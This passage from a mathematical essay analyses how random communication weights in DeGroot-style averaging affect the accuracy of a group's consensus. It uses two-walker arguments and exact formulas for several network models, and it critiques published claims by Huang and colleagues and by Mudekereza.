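A growing group with random weights becomes accurate exactly when E[H], the expected concentration of influence, goes to zero. E[H] has an exact formula for several simple communication patterns. This section assumes independent rounds.

### Two walkers in one conversation

Suppose two walkers trace the consensus back through the same conversation to an agent's signal, stepping from listener to speaker in each round. Both use the same weight matrix in a given round, but each chooses a speaker independently, according to the weights. They end at the same agent with probability H for a given conversation, and with probability E[H] averaged over all conversations.

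Walkers at agents k and l move to i and j with probability E[X(k, i)X(l, j)]. These probabilities form a table, written E[X⊗X], with a row and a column for every ordered pair of agents. For example, if a coin toss in each round decides whether Ann or Ben moves halfway to the other's belief, the table is:

| Walkers now at | Ann, Ann | Ann, Ben | Ben, Ann | Ben, Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ann | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
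| Ann, Ben | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Ben, Ann | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ben, Ben | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 5/8 |

The rows of E[X⊗X] sum to one, so the pair of walkers is a Markov chain. In the long run, the walkers are at (i, j) with probability E[π_iπ_j]. These second moments solve the influence equation for pairs, so they form the left eigenvector of E[X⊗X] with eigenvalue 1. Fagnani and Zampieri prove in *Randomized consensus algorithms over large scale networks* that the solution is unique whenever the group is certain to agree. E[H] is the sum of the eigenvector's entries for the pairs (i, i).

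In the table, the walkers separate with probability 1/4 when they are together and meet with probability 1/2 when they are apart. Over a long walk, separations and meetings are equally frequent, so the walkers are together two thirds of the time and E[H] = 2/3. This agrees with the earlier finding that Ann's influence is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If the walkers went through two separate conversations, they would end together only half the time, which is the value that average influence alone would give.

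*Distributed Averaging in Opinion Dynamics* (Berenbrink, Mallmann-Trenn and colleagues, 2022) derives the two walkers from an intermediate process. One unit of a substance starts at one agent, and the conversation runs backwards. Whenever an agent listens to others, it passes each of them a share of the substance it holds, equal to the weight it gives them. The amount that ends up with agent j is the share of j's signal in the first agent's belief, and a walker follows a single grain of the substance. If listeners copy one speaker completely, two grains that meet can never separate, which is why pure copying leaves only one signal.

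### Counting equal voices

If every signal has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ²E[H], while a plain average of N signals has variance σ²/N. The consensus is therefore as accurate as a plain average of 1/E[H] signals, so 1/E[H] is the group's effective number of equal voices. For Ann and Ben, with their coin, this number is 1.5.

The exact results below mostly concern groups in which E[π_i²] is the same for every agent and E[π_iπ_j] is the same for every pair. Write ρ for the ratio of the second quantity to the first. Because the influence weights sum to one, so does the sum of all the second moments, and

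1/E[H] = 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The first member of the group counts as one voice, and each further member adds ρ of a voice. ρ is 1 if influence is always equal and 0 if one agent always ends up with all the influence. In terms of the two walkers, ρ is the probability that one is at a given agent and the other is at a different given agent, divided by the probability that both are at the same given agent.

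### Talking in pairs

In symmetric pairwise averaging, two people meet in each round and both move a fraction q of the way towards the other's belief. Every matrix is doubly stochastic, so everyone has influence 1/n in every conversation and E[H] is exactly 1/n. When Ann and Ben meet, two walkers who are both at Ann separate with probability 2q(1 − q), and two walkers who are at Ann and Ben respectively come together with the same probability. Separating and coming together therefore balance when all positions are equally likely, which means ρ = 1.

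The walkers are still not independent. Here, two neighbouring agents average by both updating at once, so walkers at those agents can swap places in a single step. *Concentration and central limit theorem for the averaging process on ℤᵈ* (2024) points out that independent walkers in continuous time would never do this. Walkers more than one step apart do move independently.

Now suppose that only one of the two people listens. In each round a randomly chosen agent moves a fraction q towards another's belief. If Ann listens to Ben, two walkers at Ann still separate with probability 2q(1 − q). But if one walker is at Ann and the other at Ben, they meet with probability q, because the walker at Ben stays put. There are two such positions, one for each order of the walkers. Let α be the long-run probability of each position in which the walkers are together, and β that of each position in which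 they are apart. Separations and meetings balance if

2q(1 − q)α = 2qβ,

so ρ = β/α = 1 − q and

E[H] = 1/(1 + (1 − q)(n − 1)).

Average influence is 1/n for every q. The table gives results for a group of 100 in which anyone can hear anyone. The typical errors are for guesses as spread out as Galton's, and disagreement is the variance of the current beliefs.

| Fraction q moved | E[H] | Equal voices | Typical error, pounds | Expected fall in disagreement over 100 rounds |
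|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 90 | 6.5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 50.5 | 8.7 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.092 | 10.9 | 18.7 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 44 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 62 | 2% |

Frasca and Hendrickx describe a trade-off in this process: larger values of q should make agreement faster and the result less accurate. The last column shows that agreement gets faster only until q reaches about one half. In a group of n, the expected disagreement falls in each round by the fraction 2q(1 − q + q/n)/(n − 1), which is largest when q is just above 1/2. Beyond that point, a larger q makes the group both slower to agree and less accurate. Listeners who move 90 percent of the way mostly replace their own belief with the speaker's instead of mixing the two. They agree about as slowly as listeners who move 10 percent, and their final belief reflects an eighth as many voices.

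Fagnani and Zampieri's *Asymmetric Randomized Gossip Algorithms for Consensus* proves the formula for any strongly connected network in which each agent is as likely to listen as to be heard, even if some agents can't hear each other. (Its final expression for the extra error divides by n once too often, but Frasca and Hendrickx give it correctly.) The formula holds on a large circle, for example, because two effects cancel. Walkers take much longer to meet than they would if they could go anywhere, but two walkers who have just separated also stay close together.

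The variance of the consensus also doesn't depend on who starts with which belief. For given signals, this variance is the variance of the signals multiplied by q/(q + (1 − q)n). If all the people with high guesses stand on one side of the circle, the group takes longer to agree, but the consensus is no more variable than if they were spread around it.

How the group chooses its listeners does matter. Consider a star with one hub and 786 followers, and let q be one half. If each round picks a tie at random and then tosses a coin to decide which end listens, the hub listens in half of all rounds and the group has the equivalent of 394 equal voices. If each round instead picks a person at random, who then listens to a random neighbour, the hub listens in only one round in 787 on average. Berenbrink and colleagues show that average influence is then proportional to degree. The hub therefore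 has half of the influence on average, so E[H] is at least a quarter however many followers there are.

### Hearing several people

Berenbrink and colleagues also let the listener average the beliefs of k randomly chosen neighbours and move a fraction q towards that average. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of ties, they find that k has almost no effect on the variance of the consensus. That is true of its order of magnitude when q is fixed and below one, but the constants can be large. If anyone can hear anyone, two walkers who both leave the same agent choose the same speaker with probability 1/k, and the earlier argument gives

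ρ = 1 − (q/2)(1 + 1/k).

Someone who discards their own belief reduces the number of equal voices much less by adopting the average of two others than by copying one. In a group of 100, hearing two people instead of one raises that number from 11 to 33 when q = 0.9, and from 1 to 26 when q = 1. When q = 0.5, hearing ten people instead of one raises it from 50.5 to 73.

Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022), in *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, study the case in which the agent who updates adopts the average belief of their neighbours and gives their own no weight. If everyone is a neighbour of everyone else, the formula gives exactly n/2 equal voices. Elboim and colleagues also show that the expected time to come close to agreement grows no faster than a power of log n if ties are mutual, nobody has more than a fixed number of them, and the signals are independent draws from one distribution.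 In some networks with one-way ties, it grows exponentially with n.

In the random networks of Preciado and colleagues, agents hear each of the others with probability p and weight their own belief and those they hear equally. Two walkers at the same agent use the same list of names and choose the same one with probability one divided by its length. Walkers at different agents use independent lists. Preciado and colleagues solve the equation for the second moments and obtain

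ρ = p(n − 1) / (p(n − 2) + 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

For n = 100 the results are as follows.

| p | Average number of others heard | ρ | E[H] | Equal voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.0193 | 52 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.0119 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.0101 | 99 |
| 1 | 99 | 1 | 0.0100 | 100 |

The number of voices never falls below half the size of the group, however rarely people hear each other. If m is an agent's average weight on their own belief, the formula becomes ρ = (n − 1)/(n − 2 + nm), which is at least 1/2 because m can't exceed one. When conversations are very rare, nearly every listener hears one person and moves halfway toward that person's belief, as in the one-way process with q = 1/2.

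Preciado and colleagues also vary the group's size while keeping np at 5. In a group of five, everyone hears everyone, so the consensus is always the plain average. The extra variance from random communication peaks in a group of nine, at about 1.1 percent of the variance of the starting beliefs.

The loss depends heavily on what agents do when they don't hear someone. In one of Fagnani and Zampieri's models, everyone intends to give weight 1/n to each belief, but each message from another person gets through only with probability p. Listeners put the weight of any missing message on their own belief. To leading order, the group loses 2(1 − p)/(2 − p) of a voice, which is always less than one. With n = 100 and p = 0.001, it keeps 99 equal voices, compared with 52 in the random networks above. People hear each other with the same probabilities in both cases, but a listener who hears only one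 other person gives that person a weight of 1/2 in the earlier networks and 1/100 here. The smaller weight makes the group more accurate but slower to agree, since each message moves the listener only 1 percent of the way toward the speaker's belief.

### One speaker for everyone

Influence also becomes concentrated when walkers at different agents move to the same place at once. In Frasca and Fagnani's broadcasting process, everyone moves their opinion a fraction q of the way towards that of the same random speaker. Two walkers who are apart both step to the speaker with probability about q², however large the group is, so E[H] approaches q/(2 − q) instead of zero as the group grows. Even if listeners move only a tenth of the way, E[H] never falls below 1/19, the value of H for 19 equally influential agents.

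Influence is less concentrated when fewer people hear each speaker. Suppose that in a group of 787, each other person hears the speaker independently with the same probability, set so that the average audience is ten, and that listeners move halfway to the speaker's opinion. The group then has the equivalent of 113 equal voices, compared with 3 if everyone hears every speaker and 394 if each speaker has exactly one listener.

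### Random weights on a ring

In a ring studied by Mudekereza, each agent hears only the next agent around the circle. With no weight on their own beliefs, the agents would pass the signals around forever. Mudekereza lets each agent draw a new self-weight in every round, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, and give the rest to the neighbour. The group then agrees, and

E[H] = 3/(2n + 1).

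A ring of 100 has 67 equal voices. The reason becomes clearer if the self-weight can have any distribution with mean m and variance v, provided the draws are independent. Two walkers at the same agent use the same draw, so they separate with probability 2(m(1 − m) − v). Walkers at two neighbouring agents use different draws, and meet with probability m(1 − m). There are n positions of the first kind and 2n of the second. Balancing separations and meetings gives

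ρ = 1 − v/(m(1 − m)).

Fixed self-weights have no variance, so ρ = 1. If each agent either keeps its own belief or copies its neighbour's, v is as large as possible and ρ = 0. Self-weights drawn uniformly from [0, 1] have m = 1/2 and v = 1/12, so ρ = 2/3.

Mudekereza presents the ring as a case in which random dynamics boost collective intelligence. They do improve on a ring whose agents ignore their own beliefs, but that improvement requires only some self-weight, which doesn't have to be random. If every agent always gave its own belief a weight of 1 percent, the agents would agree on the plain average and the ring would have all 100 voices. Randomising the weights reduces that number by a third.

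Simultaneous listening in a fully connected group can also give exactly 3/(2n + 1), although the two networks are about as different as connected networks can be. In Fagnani and Zampieri's model, everyone chooses a random member of the group in each round, possibly themselves, and moves halfway to that person's belief.

### Does randomness harm well-connected groups?

Mudekereza argues that random dynamics tend to help sparse networks and can prevent a well-connected network from being wise. The argument depends on a family of random weights for which the whole distribution of influence is known.

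The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution from two shares to many. A draw from it consists of independent gamma amounts, each divided by their total. The shape parameters of the amounts determine the average shares, and the sum of the parameters, called the concentration, determines how closely a draw follows those averages. Suppose that in each round, agent i draws new weights from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α_i1, …, α_in, independently of the others. Suppose also that, for every agent i, these parameters sum to r_i, and that the parameters all agents have for i, α_1i, …, α_ni, also sum to r_i. By the same gamma argument as for Ann and Ben, the influence vector then has a Dirichlet distribution with parameters r_1, …, r_n.

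Write R for the sum of the r_i and s_i = r_i/R for agent i's average influence. The standard formula for Dirichlet variances gives

E[H] = (R Σ s_i² + 1)/(R + 1).

So these groups are wise if and only if the largest average influence goes to zero and R grows without bound. Mudekereza's discussion mentions both requirements, but the formal condition in Proposition 3 only limits how quickly R may grow. Read literally, it also allows groups whose R stays fixed, which are not wise.

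If every agent has the same concentration r, then R = nr and

E[H] = (r + 1)/(nr + 1).

This formula has no term for the network's structure. It applies both to a network where everyone hears everyone and to the ring, where uniform self-weights correspond to r = 2.

In a large group where everyone hears everyone with equal average weights, the concentration r determines how widely an agent spreads their weights in each round. The weights are about as concentrated as if the agent listened equally to 1 + r people. With r = 10, that is about eleven people, with a different eleven each round. With r close to zero, the agent gives nearly all their weight to one random person.

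To test well-connected networks, Mudekereza starts from a fixed matrix with no zeros and gives agent i the concentration εs_i, where s_i is the agent's influence in the fixed network. The agents' concentrations therefore sum to ε. If all agents have equal influence, each has concentration r = ε/n, which shrinks as the group grows.

| Concentration per agent | Group size | People effectively heard in a round | Equal voices |
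|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 91 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 11 | 9,091 |
| 10/n | 100 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 10/n | 10,000 | 1.0 | 11 |

With r = ε/n, E[H] tends to 1/(1 + ε) as n grows, so the group never becomes accurate. Mudekereza infers this because an upper bound on how far influence weights deviate from their averages stays positive as n grows. Such a bound can't prove failure, but the exact formula for E[H] confirms the conclusion for this family.

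The fully connected group becomes wise when r is fixed at 10. When r = 10/n, the ring fails too, with exactly as many equal voices as the fully connected group. These results do not support the number of ties as the explanation. The harm comes from each agent's attention narrowing as the group grows, from several people per round to a single random person. Mudekereza's comparison of sparse and well-connected networks changes both the breadth of attention and the number of ties, because r stays at 2 in the ring but goes to zero in the well-connected group.

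### Bounds for other groups

Most groups are not regular enough for an exact solution. Frasca and Hendrickx's bound, which requires a doubly stochastic average network, guarantees at least

(n + γ)/(1 + γ)

equal voices. As before, γ is the largest total weight given to others in a round, divided by the smallest self-weight. One-way listening has γ = q/(1 − q), and the bound then equals the exact number of voices, so no better bound in terms of γ alone is possible.

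When many people update at once, Frasca and Hendrickx replace the numerator of γ with something smaller if the weights are suitably uncorrelated:

| What is uncorrelated | Numerator of γ |
|---|---|
| The weights of different listeners | The largest total weight that one listener gives to others |
| The weights given to different speakers | The largest total weight that one speaker receives from others |
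| All weights between different agents | The largest single weight between two agents |

If listeners choose their weights independently and always keep at least a share m of their own belief, a group of n people has at least 1 + m(n − 1) equal voices. In the fully connected group of 100 people who all move halfway to a random person, this lower bound is 50.5 voices, and the true number is 67.

The bound is much weaker when agents occasionally give their own belief very little weight. In the random networks of Preciado and colleagues, an agent who happens to listen to everyone gives their own belief a weight of only 1/n, so the bound guarantees only about two voices, while the exact formula gives 84. The bound doesn't apply to Dirichlet weights, because they have no positive minimum.

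In the broadcasting process with lost messages, the average audience matters rather than the largest possible one. Frasca and Hendrickx prove that γ can be q/(1 − q) times one more than the average audience, if reception is equally likely in both directions between any two people. For the group of 787 with an average audience of ten, this guarantees 66 of the 113 voices.

Fagnani and Zampieri's most general bound does not require members to put a minimum weight on their own beliefs. If all members have the same average influence, the expected squared distance between the consensus and the plain average is at most the variance of the starting beliefs. By this measure, random communication is therefore no worse than adopting one member's belief at random. The bound is useful when the starting beliefs are known, but when they are independent signals, it guarantees only that the consensus is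 at least as accurate as a single signal.

They obtain a better bound for simultaneous listening when the group agrees quickly. In one example, each of 1,024 agents has a label of ten binary digits and listens to a random neighbour whose label differs in one digit. If listeners move halfway toward the neighbour's opinion, their bound guarantees the equivalent of at least about 293 equal voices. Frasca and Hendrickx's bound, which doesn't use the speed of agreement, guarantees 512.

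Fagnani and Zampieri also bound how far the group's average belief can drift in a single conversation, as well as its mean squared drift. If each round involves m independent random choices, each affecting at most a agents, a substantial drift is very unlikely as long as the number of rounds is small compared with n²/(a²m). For one-way listening, a and m are both 1, so a large group's average very likely stays close to its starting value for many rounds per person. If everyone hears the same speaker, a is n − 1, and the bound doesn't rule out a substantial drift even in the first round.

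## Does random communication make crowds wrong?

Huang and colleagues argue that random communication usually makes crowds wrong. They write that even if nobody in a network has privileged influence, "a large society almost always fails to converge to the truth". An earlier version, *Naive Learning in Social Networks with Random Communication* (Heidergott, Huang and Lindner, 2018), introduced that sentence with "we show". In the 2019 article, Huang and colleagues write only that a theorem, a corollary and some simulated examples "suggest" it.

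In the group with a random leader, everyone has the same average influence, but one person dominates each conversation. This example proves that a crowd can fail in this way, but the claim that large crowds almost always fail is based mainly on simulations of one kind of network.

### A ring that leans both ways

The agents form a ring, with agent 1 at the top and, if their number is odd, two neighbouring agents at the bottom. All agents keep a weight of 1/2 on their own belief and divide the rest between their two neighbours. In each round, chance selects one of two patterns for the whole ring. One pattern favours neighbours nearer the top, and the other favours neighbours nearer the bottom. If the upward pattern has probability α = 0.3, the weights are:

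| Pattern | Probability | Weight on upper neighbour | Weight on lower neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Downward | 0.7 | 3/14 | 2/7 |
| Average network | | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The top agent always gives each neighbour 1/4, and the two bottom agents each treat the other as their lower neighbour.

Neither pattern is wise on its own. If the ring used the upward pattern in every round, the top agent would have about a quarter of the influence, however large the ring. With the downward pattern, the two bottom agents would have about an eighth each. The average network is symmetric, so everyone has an average influence of 1/n.

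Huang and colleagues first simulate a ring of 25 agents. The truth is 0, and the starting beliefs fall in equal steps from 1 at the top to −1 at the bottom. Under these weights, repeating the upward pattern leads to a consensus of about 0.78, repeating the downward pattern leads to about −0.52, and the average network leads to exactly 0. With α = 0.3, the group settles on a different value in each of five random sequences of patterns, after about 200 rounds.

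They then ran 5,000 random sequences with α = 0.02 and with α = 0.73. The consensus was more often negative when the upward pattern was rare and more often positive when it was common. Average influence is equal, so the expected consensus is 0 in both cases. The less common outcomes must therefore be farther from 0 on average.

Finally, they increased the ring from 25 agents to 500 in steps of 25, with α = 0.3. For each size they drew beliefs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and arranged them from highest at the top to lowest at the bottom. The consensus came no closer to 0 as the ring grew.

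### What the early rounds decide

The strongest part of their case, which doesn't depend on the ring, is that later rounds can't bring back a belief outside the current range, because that range can only shrink. They can still change the weights on the beliefs that remain.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a first round in which heavy media coverage makes agent 1 the first expert anyone hears. Everyone moves almost all the way to agent 1's belief. If agent 1's signal was 50 pounds too high, everyone's belief is then about 50 pounds too high, and further discussion within the group will not correct the error.

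The equation π = π'X_1 implies that an agent's influence is at most the total weight the agent receives in the first round, multiplied by the largest influence weight in the conversation from the second round on. When everyone copies agent 1, agent 1 receives a total weight of n. In the ring, nobody receives a total of more than 7/6, so a single round can increase the largest influence weight by at most a sixth.

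Timing matters too. Suppose that 787 people in a ring use the average network for a while, and then everyone copies agent 1. By then agent 1's belief contains other people's signals as well, so copying it does less harm. With Galton's spread of guesses, the results are:

| Rounds of averaging before everyone copies agent 1 | Equal voices | Typical error, pounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 38 |
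| 10 | 8 | 22 |
| 100 | 25 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 79 | 7 |

The average harm from such an event depends on how likely it is to come early. If everyone copies agent 1 with probability q in each round and the ring otherwise uses its average network, E[H] is about √(q/2) in a large ring when q is small. For q = 1/200, the group has about 19 equal voices, whatever its size. If q goes to zero as the group grows, the group becomes wise.

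In an appendix, Huang and colleagues prove a related result for fixed weights: a mixture of a wise network and an unwise one is wise if the unwise network's share shrinks quickly enough. For a ring mixed with a network in which almost everyone copies agent 1, their condition requires the share to shrink faster than about 1/n². That is much stricter than necessary, because any share that goes to zero is enough here too.

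Huang and colleagues also treat it as a sign of failure when the truth falls outside the range of beliefs. But if everyone gives equal weight to all beliefs, the range shrinks to a single point after one round. With continuously distributed signals, that point almost never equals the truth exactly, though it comes arbitrarily close in a large enough group. They conclude that "the likelihood of consensus resembling the truth is zero", but they have shown at most that the consensus has zero probability of exactly equaling the truth.

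A crowd can still be right when its consensus depends on the sequence of conversations. When one randomly chosen person at a time moves halfway to another's belief, different sequences produce different consensus values. But influence in a group of n people is spread as widely as if (n + 1)/2 people shared it equally, so these values cluster more closely around the truth as the group grows.

### Accuracy along every path

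Huang and colleagues' formal definition of wisdom is also very strict. They call a growing sequence of random networks wise only if it meets two conditions. Beliefs must settle on every possible path, meaning every complete sequence of weight matrices. And for any choice of one path per group size, the long-run beliefs must converge in probability to the truth as the group grows. Because the paths are fixed in this second condition, only the signals are random.

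The ring fails this test, and no simulation is needed to show it. On one possible path, every round uses the upward pattern, so the top agent keeps a quarter of the influence. This path has probability zero, since even 100 upward rounds in a row have a probability of only 0.3¹⁰⁰, but under the definition a single failing path is enough for the ring to fail.

Symmetric pairwise averaging also fails, even though everyone has influence 1/n with probability one, because on one possible path agent 1 never meets anybody and keeps the original signal forever. Huang and colleagues say that a group is wise under their definition if all its matrices are symmetric. That is true if each matrix would produce agreement when applied repeatedly on its own, but the matrix for a meeting between two people in a larger group does not meet this condition.

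Mudekereza's definition avoids these problems by including the probability of each path. Under this definition, a group can have disastrous paths and still be wise if their total probability goes to zero as the group grows.

### The ring with independent signals

By this standard, the answer for the ring depends on whether E[H] goes to zero. Huang and colleagues used simulations because they had no closed-form solution, and Mudekereza doesn't calculate E[H] for this ring either. Frasca and Hendrickx's bound guarantees only about two equal voices here, because all agents change their weights at the same time. They note that simultaneous, correlated updates can keep the error from shrinking, but don't always do so.

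We can get a much better bound from the two walkers who trace the consensus back through the same conversation. In each round, each walker stays put with probability 1/2. Averaged over the two patterns, a walker who moves is equally likely to go either way around the ring. Two arcs of the ring separate the walkers, and we can follow the product of the arcs' lengths:

- If the walkers are together, the product is zero. With probability 1/2 exactly one of them moves, which makes the product n − 1. The average gain is therefore at least (n − 1)/2.
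- If the walkers are apart, they are on average as likely to lengthen one arc as the other. A change of Δ in the length of one arc then reduces the product by Δ² on average, and the average of Δ² is at most 2. Neighbouring walkers who swap places leave the product unchanged, which only makes the average loss smaller.

Over a long walk, gains and losses must balance. The walkers are together a fraction E[H] of the time, so E[H] · (n − 1)/2 is at most 2(1 − E[H]), which gives

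E[H] ≤ 4/(n + 3).

The ring is therefore wise for any α that the model allows, provided the signals are independent and unbiased. For α = 0.3, a more careful calculation shows that the ring of 25 is at least as accurate as a plain average of 18 signals, and the ring of 500 is at least as accurate as a plain average of 360. If the 500 signals have a standard deviation of 1, the ring's typical error is at most 0.053, compared with 0.045 for the plain average of all 500.

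### Why the simulated rings failed

The simulations produced a different result because Huang and colleagues sorted the beliefs, which breaks their assumption that every agent's signal is independent and unbiased. With 500 draws from the standard normal distribution, the top agent's expected belief is about 3, and the bottom agent's is about −3.

Let G be the weighted average of the top three beliefs, with half the weight on agent 1, minus the average of the bottom two. Everyone between these two ends receives as much weight as they give, so the plain average of all beliefs changes only because of G. An upward round raises this average by G/(3n), and a downward round lowers it by G/(7n) when α = 0.3.

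If the signals are independent, the beliefs at both ends soon become averages of many signals, so G shrinks long before the ring agrees. If the beliefs are sorted, people near the top hear only others with high beliefs, and G stays large for a number of rounds proportional to n². The random changes over that time add up to an amount proportional to √(n²) · 1/n, so the error doesn't shrink as the ring grows. In the simulation with sorted normal beliefs, the standard deviation of the consensus stays above 0.13 in large rings.

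Sorting alone isn't enough to cause the failure, because the average network would still lead to the plain average. Agents must also change direction together. Elboim and colleagues study rings whose agents update one at a time, each adopting the average belief of their two neighbours. They prove that the consensus has variance at most 2/n for any starting beliefs between −1 and 1. For a ring, they also give the exact variance, which is smaller when neighbours start with similar beliefs.

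The table compares rings of 500 agents whose beliefs run in equal steps from 1 to −1. The simultaneous process uses Huang and colleagues' patterns with α = 0.3.

| Who updates | Position of beliefs | Standard deviation of consensus | Shrinks as the ring grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, using the same pattern | Sorted | About 0.08 | No |
| Everyone, using the same pattern | Random | At most 0.016 | Yes |
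| One agent at a time | Sorted | 0.0003 | Yes |
| One agent at a time | Random | 0.026 | Yes |

When agents update one at a time, sorting even makes the consensus more accurate, because an agent who adopts the neighbours' average hardly changes their own belief. The error fails to shrink only when beliefs are sorted and agents' attention shifts simultaneously. This could happen in a real society, for example if like-minded people live near each other and the news turns everyone's attention towards one side and then the other. But this finding is much narrower than the claim that almost all large crowds fail.

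Huang and colleagues also support their claim with a hiring committee whose members announce their preferences in turn. As in other cascades, the first few choices can outweigh all the later signals, but only because members hear nothing but each other's choices. In the averaging model, people hear each other's beliefs, so a dissenting signal still changes the listener's belief.

### Mudekereza's reply

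Mudekereza calls Huang and colleagues' answer "very negative" and replies that random communication can help or harm a crowd. The criterion for accuracy supports this reply because it separates the group with a random leader from groups whose influence spreads out as they grow. Together with the bound above, it shows that influence also spreads out as the ring grows.

In an online appendix, Mudekereza offers a different explanation for the simulated failures, attributing them to at least one technical restriction. Huang and colleagues draw their weights from a finite collection of matrices, which Mudekereza argues makes it unlikely that the crowd will even agree.

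The argument, in Proposition 13, uses the rank of a matrix. A weight matrix has rank one when all its rows are identical, so that one round of it makes everyone agree. Suppose that there are k possible matrices, counting every product that the group could ever form, and that each has rank one independently with probability φ. Then the probability that the group can reach consensus is

1 − (1 − φ)ᵏ.

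In Mudekereza's example, k = 2 and every rank from 1 to n is equally likely, so φ = 1/n. The probability of consensus is then about 8 percent for 25 agents, and it goes to zero as the group grows.

This doesn't apply to the ring, because the proposition requires a finite number of matrix products, and repeating the upward pattern alone produces infinitely many different ones. Huang and colleagues assume only a finite number of matrices to draw from. The ring also satisfies Mudekereza's own condition for consensus, because enough upward rounds in a row give everyone a share of every signal. Its members therefore agree with probability one.

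The formula can fail even when the number of products is finite, because the ranks of particular matrices aren't random. In another of Mudekereza's examples, in each round either everyone gives equal weight to all beliefs or everyone keeps their own. Any product of these two matrices is itself one of the two, so k = 2. Their ranks are 1 and n, and the group is certain to agree on the plain average. Symmetric pairwise averaging also has finitely many matrices, one for each pair of people, and it is wise.

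Having infinitely many possible matrices doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose that in each round, everyone gives a random leader a weight that can take any value between 0.8 and 1. There are infinitely many possible matrices, but the first leader still ends up with at least 0.8 of the influence.

Proposition 14 in the same appendix gives conditions under which agents with an unrestricted collection of matrices agree on average. Agents can agree on average and still disagree permanently in every conversation, as when two agents either keep or swap their beliefs. Nor does agreement on average determine whether the average is close to the truth. Mudekereza's answer to Huang and colleagues therefore depends on the criterion for accuracy, not on the number of possible matrices.

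Huang and colleagues are right that measuring the average network can't show whether a crowd is accurate. Infinitely many mixtures of patterns have the ring's average network, and a researcher who observes only the average can't tell which one people are using. This is why they describe their model as unsuitable for fitting to data. But the same ambiguity prevents a researcher from concluding that the crowd is wrong. To find out, the researcher would need data on how often people's attention shifts together and whether people with similar beliefs are close to each other in the network.

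### Intervening early

Since the range of beliefs only shrinks, Mudekereza infers that interventions are more likely to work early in a conversation. Mudekereza compares this with research by Raj Chetty and Nathaniel Hendren on Moving to Opportunity, in which children whose families moved earlier had better long-run outcomes. That research is about neighbourhoods and doesn't test whether intervening early in a conversation makes beliefs more accurate.

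In the model, however, a planner can greatly reduce the error by arranging the first round. Suppose people first meet in separate groups of at least ten, and everyone gives equal weight to each belief in their group. Even if one person then dominates the rest of the conversation completely, that person's belief is already an average of at least ten signals, so H is at most 1/10 whatever happens later. With Galton's spread of guesses, the typical error is at most about 20 pounds, compared with 62 if the same person had dominated from the start.

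Starting with discussions in groups of ten isn't enough to make a growing crowd wise, because if one speaker dominated the later rounds, the consensus would still reflect only about ten people's opinions. The first groups would have to grow with the crowd, or the later rounds would have to spread influence widely. A planner must also control how much weight people give each other, because copying who listens to whom from an accurate society isn't enough.

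The possible gain is small if early rounds are already balanced. In the ring of 500 with independent signals and α = 0.3, a perfect first round would reduce the typical error from at most 0.053 to 0.045. Once everyone agrees, changing the weights has no effect, because any average of identical beliefs is that same belief, and only new information can bring the group closer to the truth.

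## What the result assumes about signals and about averaging

The criterion E[M] → 0 guarantees accuracy only if the signals are independent, have no systematic error and don't affect who listens to whom. The ring with sorted beliefs didn't meet these conditions. Everyone must also keep averaging. Some departures from these conditions only add noise, which a larger crowd can remove, but others leave an error that doesn't shrink as the crowd grows.

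### Shared sources

Suppose that the competitors at the livestock show all read the same newspaper article about the ox before guessing. If the article is wrong, their errors lean the same way. Let every signal have variance σ² and every pair of signals correlation r. For given influence weights, the variance of the consensus is

Σ_i π_i²σ² + Σ_{i≠j} π_iπ_j rσ² = σ²(H + r(1 − H)),

because the weights sum to one. Averaging over conversations gives

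variance of the consensus = σ²(r + (1 − r)E[H]).

If the signals have variance σ² and each pair has correlation r, the variance of the group's estimate never falls below rσ², however evenly the group spreads influence. The estimate is therefore no more accurate than an equal-weighted average of 1/r independent signals. If 787 people have equal influence and Galton's spread of guesses, a correlation of 0.01 raises the typical error from 2.2 pounds to 6.6, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 19.7.

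Mudekereza proves a version of the theorem that allows some correlation, provided that the absolute covariances of all pairs of signals, given the influence weights, add up to no more than a fixed bound as the group grows. Since the number of pairs grows as n², a common correlation r would have to shrink like 1/n², although the formula above shows that any r that goes to zero is enough. The condition also excludes groups in which the correlation is harmless, such as one where each person shares a source with one partner. The n/2 covariances then add up to an amount proportional to n, but each pair is at worst equivalent to one person with both partners' influence.

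It is enough to bound, for each agent, the variance of their signal plus the absolute values of its covariances with everyone else's signals. If this sum is at most B for every agent, the variance of the consensus is at most B · E[H], because π_iπ_j is at most (π_i² + π_j²)/2. If each agent shares a source with one partner, B is at most 2σ².

Mudekereza's version also states that a group can be accurate only if E[M] goes to zero, which is false when signals can be correlated. Suppose Ann's and Ben's errors are always equal and opposite, and each has 45 percent of the influence in every group. The other n − 2 agents have independent signals and split the remaining 10 percent equally. Ann's and Ben's errors cancel, so the variance is 0.01σ²/(n − 2) and the group becomes accurate as n grows, although E[M] stays at 0.45. The covariances add up to σ² in every group, so Mudekereza's condition holds.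 We could fill the gap in Mudekereza's proof for independent signals, but we can't when signals can be correlated.

Correlation also changes how much influence each person should have. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (Razaq and Altafini, 2025) gives an example with three equally reliable people, two of whom have identical errors. The best weights are 1/4 for each of those two and 1/2 for the third, so the pair together has the same weight as the third person.

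The best weight can even be negative. In another of their examples, two people's signals have variances of 2 and 60 and a covariance of 10. The plain average has a variance of 20.5, and the more accurate signal alone has a variance of 2. Giving the more accurate person a weight of 1.19 and the other −0.19 reduces the variance to 0.48. The second person's error is on average five times the first's, so if the second person guesses higher than the first, both are probably too high and the best estimate lies below both guesses. Ordinary averaging can't produce an estimate below both guesses because its weights are never negative.

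### Biased signals

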